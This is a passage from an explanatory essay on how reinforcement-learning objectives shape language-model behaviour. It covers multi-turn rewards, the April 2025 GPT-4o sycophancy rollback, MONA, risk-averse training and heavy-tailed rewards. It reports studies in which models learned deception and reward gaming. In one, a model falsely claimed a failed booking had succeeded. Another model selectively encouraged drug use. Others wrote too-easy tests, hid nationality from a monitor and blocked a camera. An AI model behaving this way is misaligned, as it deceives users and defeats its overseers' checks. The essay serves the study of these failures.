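A guess solves half of these problems immediately, so it scores 0.5 on average, while a question scores 0 because it solves nothing by itself. If half of the customers who got the wrong instructions come back for the right ones and the rest give up, guessing has solved 75% of problems by the end of the conversation. If 95% of customers answer the question and then get the right instructions, asking solves 95%. Training on single replies favours guessing, although the company would prefer the assistant to ask.

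Real raters would probably widen the gap, because they often score instructions without trying them. A clear, friendly but wrong answer might get 0.8, the same as a right one. Such scoring errors add to the gap that would remain even with perfect raters.

Raters could solve the original problem by giving the question credit for what it is likely to achieve later. Training could still proceed one reply at a time, but the score would include a forecast, and how well this works would depend largely on where the forecast comes from.

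### Answering too early and sticking to it

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when users reveal a task gradually. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user give at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

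Fifteen models averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a full solution too soon, and keep relying on it after the user supplied new information.

Rewarding single replies would encourage this behaviour, but Laban and Hayashi compared finished models without varying how developers had trained them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do these tasks and that the trouble comes from a gap between what users intend and how models interpret them.

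*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced 70–90% of errors in such conversations to the model's own earlier replies. It used GPT-4o to trace the errors and included only problems the model usually solved when it had all the information. The final answer resembled the previous one about equally often in conversations that ended well and in those that ended badly, so the models seem to stick to earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound.

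Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They compared models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, asking them to try again after wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that the model had not already given in that conversation.

| Model size and training algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
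| 0.5B, GRPO | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| 1.5B, Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| 7B, PPO | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| 32B, DAPO | 78.0 | 65.7 |

They also trained their own model on single turns. On about 70% of the problems it failed, it gave the same wrong answer five times in a row.

Their explanation is that single-turn training concentrates probability on a few answers. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, two independent attempts match with probability $\sum_y q(y)^2$. A model that puts 90% on one answer therefore repeats itself at least 81% of the time, unless it has learned to respond to feedback that its answer was wrong, which single-turn training never provides.

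Liu, Wang and colleagues then gave models up to five attempts per problem during training, telling them only to try again after each failure. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 88.5% of held-out maths problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.0%, compared with 85.1%. First attempts improved too. However, a 3B model trained on factual questions did worse on school maths with the multi-turn method (85.0% against 89.1%). The researchers trained no model larger than 7B. Deployers gain from the extra attempts only if someone can tell when an answer is right.

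### Rewarding the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that it could favour a question. They score a reply $m_j$, given the conversation so far $h_j$, by

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(h_j,\, m_j,\, \text{later turns})\right]$$

where $R^*$ judges the whole conversation and the average runs over simulated continuations. $R^*$ adds a score for the final result to an AI judge's score for engagement, and subtracts a penalty for length. Another language model plays the user. To save computation, the simulation stops after a fixed number of further turns.

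The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same base model prompted to ask questions. The share of code that passed its tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. The interactivity score for document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92, but this is weaker evidence of a better assistant because the reward already included an AI judge's rating of interactivity. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and participants spent 10.4% less time.

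The best evidence on the effect of how much of the conversation the score covers comes from a controlled training comparison on document editing. Wu and colleagues applied the same mix of rewards to the immediate reply alone, then with one, two or three simulated turns added. Including the simulated turns produced better documents in shorter conversations, though the comparison used a simulated user.

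A reward that covers several turns may not be enough if it is given only for correct answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, argue that such a reward still encourages the model to attempt a full answer at every turn. In some training conversations, they withheld part of the problem and rewarded the model for declining to answer. Performance on tasks like Laban and Hayashi's rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Chen and colleagues object that abstaining does not help when a user corrects a detail after the model has already answered.

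A developer can pursue long-term results with ordinary single-reply training software. Jiang and colleagues propose that the developer deploy its assistant, record how conversations turn out, fit a model $Q^\pi(s,a)$ that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation $s$ and a candidate reply $a$, and then use $Q^\pi$ as the reward in GRPO. They prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's in every situation, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. In the wireless example, an accurate $Q^\pi$ would be 0.95 for the question and 0.75 for the guess. The method beat single-turn and multi-turn alternatives in six simulated negotiation tasks.

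Fitting such a model takes many recorded outcomes, and slow outcomes are scarce. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, describe a video service that records clicks immediately, return visits weekly and subscription renewals even more slowly. They suggest using the plentiful clicks to train a small family of policies, then using the scarce long-term data only to choose among them. In a numerical example where clicks were enough to learn 49 of 50 parameters, this cut the long-term data needed by about 98%. The method helps only if at least one of those policies does well in the long term.

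### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI explained the withdrawal in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the sycophancy.

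Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company had to weigh the testers' doubts against the favourable results, and it released the model.

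The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

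In its first post, OpenAI blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second post describes a problem closer to a flawed signal with too much influence.

The flawed signal explains more of what happened than the short episodes do. A careful reader could have marked down most of the flattery without knowing what it led to, and the expert testers noticed something odd just by using the model. The primary signal had limited sycophancy before the update, and it apparently also scored single responses, since OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as rating responses to a prompt. Training on short episodes had therefore been tolerable while the scores were better.

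Rewarding one reply at a time still contributed to the problem. A thumbs-up reflects how the user feels about a reply before acting on it, and some of the harms OpenAI lists, such as emotional over-reliance, can develop over many conversations in which each reply looks harmless. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting these harms because they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward.

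No one can tell exactly how much each cause contributed. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and neither post reports retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed or only the window lengthened. OpenAI attributed this deployment failure partly to the training objective, but the evidence that the signal and its weight contributed is much stronger than the evidence that the length of the window did.

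### Training on users' approval

Several months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how much this kind of feedback can change a model's behavior. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described urges, such as to use drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. When only 2% of users rated replies this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse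 than before training.

Better scores would prevent much of this, since an outside judge can see that encouraging drug use is harmful. The false booking is a mixed case, because a rater who saw the tool's error message would catch it immediately, but delaying the reward until the day of travel would also reveal it.

Williams and colleagues tried removing conversations that an AI judge flagged as harmful. The model stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the total.

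A longer window can also create new incentives to manipulate people. In a third setting, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the model higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Training rewarded this first reply only because the objective included ratings from later in the conversation. The researchers describe this setting as unrealistic. In exploratory runs with up to 10 steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer windows are safer.

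One alternative is to let evaluators see the consequences of a reply before they score it. *RLHS* (2025) showed them simulated outcomes in three consultancy tasks. Models trained on this delayed feedback were significantly more useful than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied.

Longer episodes do not help if the same flawed reward model scores every turn. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a counselling model against a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. In single-turn training, the reward kept rising while the counselling model's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

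They then let the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, even though the reward model could now see earlier replies and might have penalised repetition. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons, chosen to discourage the habits it had rewarded, did not stop the decline in single-turn training either. The policy learned mostly different habits that the retrained reward model still rewarded.

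Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn experiment used longer episodes, but its reward was the average score of the individual replies. Unlike CollabLLM's reward, it did not measure how the conversation turned out. The result is therefore evidence against using multi-turn training to fix bad scores, but it doesn't show how much a good measure of the outcome would help. Penalising suspicious habits that another language model found during training did keep MindEval scores high, in both single-turn and multi-turn training.

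### Keeping the window short on purpose

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes advantages of short-sighted training. A system rewarded for the eventual results of its plans may learn plans that nobody understands. When the score is imperfect, some of these will be multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps to earn an undeserved high return. Training each step only on its own reward gives the system no incentive to prepare a hack for later.

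The obvious drawback is that such a system would never ask the customer about the lights. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, deals with this by adding a forecast from an overseer. In situation $s$, the system chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the wireless example, a well-informed supervisor would give the guess $0.5 + 0.25$ and the question $0 + 0.95$. The assistant would learn to ask, even though each update considers one reply.

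The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under that condition, the system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer now.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each built to contain a multi-step hack.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, then wrote bad code that passed them. This earned a high reward, but the code did poorly on independent tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

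The second involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. The MONA model performed about as well as it could without using nationality.

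The third was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA's agent did not.

In the two language model environments, both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. In these controlled comparisons, the method that didn't count later rewards towards earlier steps gave the designers more of what they wanted. However, the episodes had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

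Agents trained with MONA almost always earn less of the measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way, and they cannot easily learn a good strategy that their overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and patch.

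The protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the forecast. When the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the loan task, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned. By the same reasoning, Jiang's method offers little protection, because $Q^\pi$ comes from observed outcomes even though each update covers one reply. If the support company fitted $Q^\pi$ to whether customers return within 30 days, an assistant could score well by annoying customers so much that they don't come back. A supervisor predicting the value of each reply would reward that only if they mistook it for good support.

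MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because a model can gain reward for flattery within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem their method cannot solve. Developers using MONA must also decide how much behaviour counts as one step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. Developers can also count rewards from a few further steps before relying on the overseer's forecast. In the grid environment, a longer horizon allowed the agent to succeed with less accurate forecasts but made it more likely to block the camera.

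## Maximising an average when rare failures matter

Training maximises the average return across rollouts, even when episodes are the right length and a perfect overseer scores them. This objective is risk neutral, meaning that a certain return of 1 counts the same as an equal chance of 0 or 2, but few deployers are risk neutral about serious harm.

Suppose policy A always scores 1.00. Policy B scores 1.02, except that once in 100,000 uses it causes a disaster scored at −100. B's average is about 1.019, so training favours B. Over 100,000 uses, B gains about 2,000 points over A through improvements that nobody would notice, and loses about 101 in the disaster. If the deployer allows only one disaster in a million uses, B's disaster rate is ten times the limit.

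A larger penalty would put A ahead, but as with the support assistant, a policy with a big enough everyday gain could still score higher at the same risk.

### Failures too rare to learn from

The support assistant example also shows that a penalty does nothing if the failure never comes up in training. A failure that happens once in ten million uses has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a million rollouts, yet it would happen about a hundred times in a billion uses.

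Very large penalties also make the training signal erratic. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million rollouts and carries a penalty of 10 million points, so it lowers the average score by 1 point per rollout. A run of a million rollouts will usually contain no failures, so the estimated reduction will be 0. If the failure occurs once, the estimate will be 10 points.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains why the problem gets worse as training succeeds. The usual algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, so bad outputs receive fewer direct updates as they become rarer. The probability of an unsampled bad output can fall only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the model generalises from similar bad outputs.

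A simple case shows how slow this becomes. Let a model choose between a good and a bad output, with probability $p$ for the bad one, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in their rewards. If a single parameter $z$ sets the odds of the bad output, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = -\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

so the push against the bad output shrinks along with $p$. Each push also moves $p$ by an amount proportional to $p$. With small, plain gradient steps, $p$ therefore falls roughly as one over the number of steps, and making a rare failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as much training, even if the gradient is exact.

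Zhao and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in a toy experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to complete "This man is a" without toxic language. They limited the output to two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words instead of estimating it from samples. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress.

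Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-scoring outputs that the main model might produce, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. In the toy experiment this pushed the probability of offensive words much lower with almost no difference in average reward, so average reward alone would not have shown which model was safer.

In later tests on models of 135 million and about a billion parameters, with replies of at most 20 and 100 tokens, RePULSe again gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs. It did so even though the main model received half as many updates as in the standard runs. The method may be harder to use on a well-trained model, because such a model produces few bad outputs for the second model to learn from. The method also requires developers to build a model designed to produce harmful text.

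Rare failures are hard to measure as well as to train away. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs to observe about three million representative uses with no failures. In 2025, Jones and others at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast such failures. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a harmful response, which can be far too small to show up in ordinary sampling. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

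### How many crashes a driving reward tolerates

Reward functions for driving can show whether designers penalise disasters anywhere near heavily enough. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for cars. They compared three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Nine reward functions were specified in enough detail for them to calculate the return $G$ of each trip.

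Their method finds the risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, this indifference point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, a crash scores −200, and staying parked scores 0. Two successful trips then make up for one crash, so driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success, $p$, is two thirds. If each crash happens five kilometres into a trip, driving has a higher expected score than parking for any car that averages more than 25 kilometres per collision.

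Seven of the nine reward functions gave a trip that was certain to end in a crash a higher return than staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would give driving a higher return than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, so real safety standards don't apply to it. The analysis concerns formulas in research papers and does not show that any released car drove this way.

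The problem here is the size of the penalty. Suppose parking scores 0, a successful trip scores 1, and the designer will accept one crash per 100,000 successful trips. If the designer scores a crash at −100,000, driving has a higher average score than parking only when crashes are rarer than that. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend changing the risk tolerance implied by the reward while still maximising the expected reward.

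Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system learned a satisfactory policy, which tends to select penalties that make learning easy.

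### Training on the worst cases

A developer can also change how the objective combines returns. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, write it for a return $R$ as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\big]$$

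where $q_\alpha(R)$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. This form works when scores vary continuously. When many outcomes share one score, as policy B's do, the calculation needs a more general form, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use for training:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - R)_+\big]\Big\}$$

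Here $(\eta - R)_+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't.

Policy A scores 1.00 for every $\alpha$. For B, the best threshold is 1.02, which gives a score of $1.02 - 0.00101/\alpha$. Over the worst one in a thousand outcomes, B scores about 0.01, far below A. Over the worst tenth, B scores 1.010, slightly above A. The scores are equal at an $\alpha$ of about 5%, so CVaR protects the deployer only if $\alpha$ is below that, where the disaster makes up enough of the tail to pull B's score below A's.

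Chaudhary and colleagues applied the idea to RLHF. They first trained the model on every rollout so that it would learn what success looks like, then gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring rollouts in each batch. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They tested it on the most negative openings, giving higher scores to more positive text.

Ordinary RLHF raised the average score on these openings to −1.16, from −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning. The risk-averse version reached −0.44, but results varied a lot across the three training runs (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51), so the size of this gain is uncertain. Toxicity also fell in two other tasks. However, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4, meaning that the model predicted a fixed set of positive reviews slightly less well.

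When Chaudhary and colleagues increased risk aversion by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, the average reward over 5,000 test prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity worsened from 46.3 to 48.6. At any $\alpha$ in that range, B would still beat A. The experiment shows that a model can learn to handle difficult prompts better, but those prompts were common in its training data, so the result is little evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

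Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters by training separate copies of a 70-million-parameter model at different levels and measuring how harmful each copy's replies were. The table gives average safety scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of replies, where higher is safer.

| Trained on the worst | Score over the worst 20% | Score over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
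| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

In this task, caution improved the worst replies without lowering scores over the broader group. On film reviews, the most cautious model again did better on the worst 20% but scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, against 0.89 for the least cautious. The standard deviations there were about 0.25, so the difference may be noise. An automatic scorer produced all these numbers, and a model can learn to exploit such a scorer.

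Liu and colleagues' main proposal is a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that a deployer can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. It nearly matched models trained separately for each value of $\alpha$ they tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

CVaR still has the sampling problem. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, a developer needs a million rollouts, on average, to get one from the tail. Zhao and colleagues use this point to argue for actively searching for bad outputs.

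### Limits on average harm

A constraint states the deployer's limit separately from the reward. In constrained RLHF, developers train one model to score usefulness $R$ and another to score harm $C$, and then solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted average harm. Training typically enforces the limit with a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds it and falls while the policy stays within it. The developer no longer has to guess the right weight in advance.

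A policy can meet the limit and still cause serious harm, because $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is itself an average. Both Chaudhary's and Liu's teams object that very safe replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose a harm model gives −1 to a clearly safe reply and +50 to a dangerous one, and the average must not exceed 0. A policy that gives dangerous replies 1% of the time averages −0.49, which is within the limit.

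A developer can prevent this by scoring harm as 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise. The average is then the probability of harm, and extra safety in one reply cannot cancel harm in another. The support company's limit takes this form. As an earlier section showed, such a limit can violate the independence and continuity axioms, so no single reward reproduces it.

Even a limit on the probability of harm averages over users. A policy can cause harm in one in a million conversations overall but in one in ten conversations about, say, recovering a damaged disk, if those make up one in 100,000 of the total. Liu and colleagues' version of CVaR has a related weakness. It takes the worst replies to each prompt and then averages across prompts, so good results on most prompts can offset a prompt that always goes badly. Chaudhary and colleagues instead rank all the rollouts in a batch together, which keeps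 the emphasis on the worst prompts.

### Averaging across several rewards

Many training runs score each response on several criteria and average the scores, so a high score on one criterion can offset a failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this constraint neglect in *RVPO*. They start from GDPO, a variant of GRPO that puts the criteria on a common scale. For each criterion, GDPO subtracts the mean score of the group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the resulting scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$.

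Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO) replaces that average with a soft minimum:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{e^{-kZ_1} + \dots + e^{-kZ_M}}{M} \;\approx\; \bar Z - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{Var}(Z)$$

When $k$ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average $\bar Z$, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest score. The approximation on the right holds when the scores are close together. A response that scores 1.5 on accuracy and −1.5 on safety averages 0, the same as one that scores 0 on both. With $k = 1$, the uneven response gets −0.86, while the even one still gets 0.

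Montero and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring guides. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
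| GRPO with one overall score | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Lowest score only | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO clearly beat GDPO, but asking the judge for a single overall score did nearly as well as RVPO at the best checkpoint. The overall score could reflect a serious failure without any special formula. RVPO's larger advantage was that its scores held up better as training continued, at least at this size. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO with one overall score finished at 0.160 and RVPO at 0.152.

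The variance in RVPO is across criteria within one response, so the method does not directly protect against rare, terrible responses. It also gives extra weight to whichever criterion scores lowest, even if it scores low because the judge is unreliable. When Montero and colleagues flipped half of one criterion's verdicts at random, optimising the lowest score alone gave that criterion 2.1 times the weight it would have under equal weighting, and RVPO gave it 1.2 times. They detected no resulting drop in HealthBench scores.

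Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation puts the criteria on a common scale, but it also removes any weight applied beforehand. If a developer first multiplies the safety scores by ten, the division cancels the factor of ten. Developers who want safety to count for more have to apply the weight afterwards.

### Rare errors in the reward

An average is also sensitive to rare, extremely high scores. If a reward model occasionally gives a bad response an enormous score, a policy can raise its average by producing slightly more of those responses. The error is in the scores, but averaging determines how much damage it does.

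The KL penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the policy close to a reference model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* why it can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For any such distribution, any KL limit above zero and any target average score, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. Kwa and others named this problem catastrophic Goodhart in 2024.

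Suppose a response from the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL distance of about 0.08 from the reference model. Scores above a million occur once in a trillion responses, but at the same KL distance a policy can produce them about 0.4% of the time, which raises the average by at least 3,900. This is possible because the KL distance grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes, which rises much more slowly than the scores.

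Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence instead, which penalises large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. At order 2, the two policies in the example have divergences of about 4.6 and 16.5, so a limit that permits the first can exclude the second. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise.

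The KL result shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. A run that never samples a one-in-a-trillion response cannot directly reinforce it, so here the sampling problem protects the developer. The protection is weaker if the model can reach extreme scores through a series of smaller exploits. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore altered the scores to create heavy tails in some experiments and attacked the reward model with chosen tokens in others. A right-or-wrong check that scores 0 or 1 cannot produce heavy tails.

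### A bet that gains on average and ruins almost everyone

When results compound, the average can mislead even if every score is accurate and no single outcome is a disaster. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a player starts with 100 points and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the total by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

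The average gain is 5% per toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of the four are below the starting 100. One head and one tail multiply the total by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, the median total is about half a point, but the average is about 13,000 because a shrinking group of very lucky players keeps it up.

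A process is ergodic when the average over many players at one moment equals the average for one player over a long time. The coin game is non-ergodic because the two differ. Average reward per step, the usual alternative to discounting in tasks that never end, does not solve this problem because it still takes an expectation over possible histories, as Sheng and Baumann (2025) point out in *Beyond expected value*. They add a measure of one history's long-run growth to the objective.

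Baumann and colleagues let an agent choose what fraction $F$ of its total to bet on each toss, and trained it with PPO. They then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, and its median total was 0.00025. When they instead trained it on changes in the logarithm of its total, the median was 5,645.

The first agent had met its objective, since PPO had found a policy with a very high average, even though that policy ruined nearly everyone who followed it. When Baumann and colleagues ran the agent a million times, its mean was about 48,000, well above the 15,883 that the second agent averaged over 100 runs.

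The logarithm works because it turns repeated multiplication into addition. The average change in the logarithm per toss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.5F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.4F)$$

which is highest at $F = 0.25$. Betting a quarter of the total each time gives a typical player growth of about 0.6% per toss. Gamblers and investors know this as the Kelly criterion.

### Whether deployed models face compounding

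An AI agent that trades with its own accumulated profits is close to the coin game. Most uses of language models differ because success in one conversation does not multiply the stakes of the next. For a company that runs a support assistant, for example, the total is close to a sum over separate conversations, and a sum of many independent results stays near its average.

Irreversible damage is more common. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed.

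The problem in this example comes from short episodes at least as much as from averaging. If an episode covers the robot's whole working life, the expected total includes the deliveries lost when the robot is destroyed. The safe route then has the higher expected total for any working life of 23 trips or more. The same issue arises with an agent that can permanently delete data, and a longer episode would address much of it.

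The evidence on compounding comes from mathematics and simulations. For deployed language models it remains a theoretical mismatch.

### The case for expected value

Supporters of expected value can accept everything in the coin game, because the agent that bet sensibly was also maximising an expectation, the expected logarithm of its total. The mistake was to average points instead of utility, which in economics is a measure of how much an outcome matters to a person. If doubling your money always adds the same amount of utility, then halving it always subtracts that amount, and maximising expected utility makes you cautious.

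The same reasoning applies to policies A and B. If a disaster is worth −100 when an ordinary use is worth 1, the deployer should choose B and drop the one-in-a-million limit. If that conclusion seems absurd, −100 was the wrong value for a disaster. For anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behind expected utility, there is a scale on which the average ranks policies correctly, but Knox's driving rewards show how far designers can be from finding it. CVaR and variance penalties may then be ways of coping with badly chosen numbers.

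This defence is convincing when harms are separate and simply add up, but weaker when the damage depends on how many happen together. A company might survive 1,000 wiped disks spread over ten years but go bankrupt if all 1,000 were wiped in one afternoon. This could realistically happen because every copy of a deployed model has the same weights, so one unusual request that spreads online can trigger the same failure in all of them.

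A utility function for the whole deployment could penalise the thousandth wiped disk in one afternoon far more than the first. Training on single conversations cannot do this, because it scores each rollout without considering what other copies of the model are doing. A developer could raise the penalty for every wiped disk to account for the risk of many at once, but would have to estimate how often the failures will coincide, and the training runs contain no information about that.

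## Right-or-wrong scoring, guessing and loss of variety

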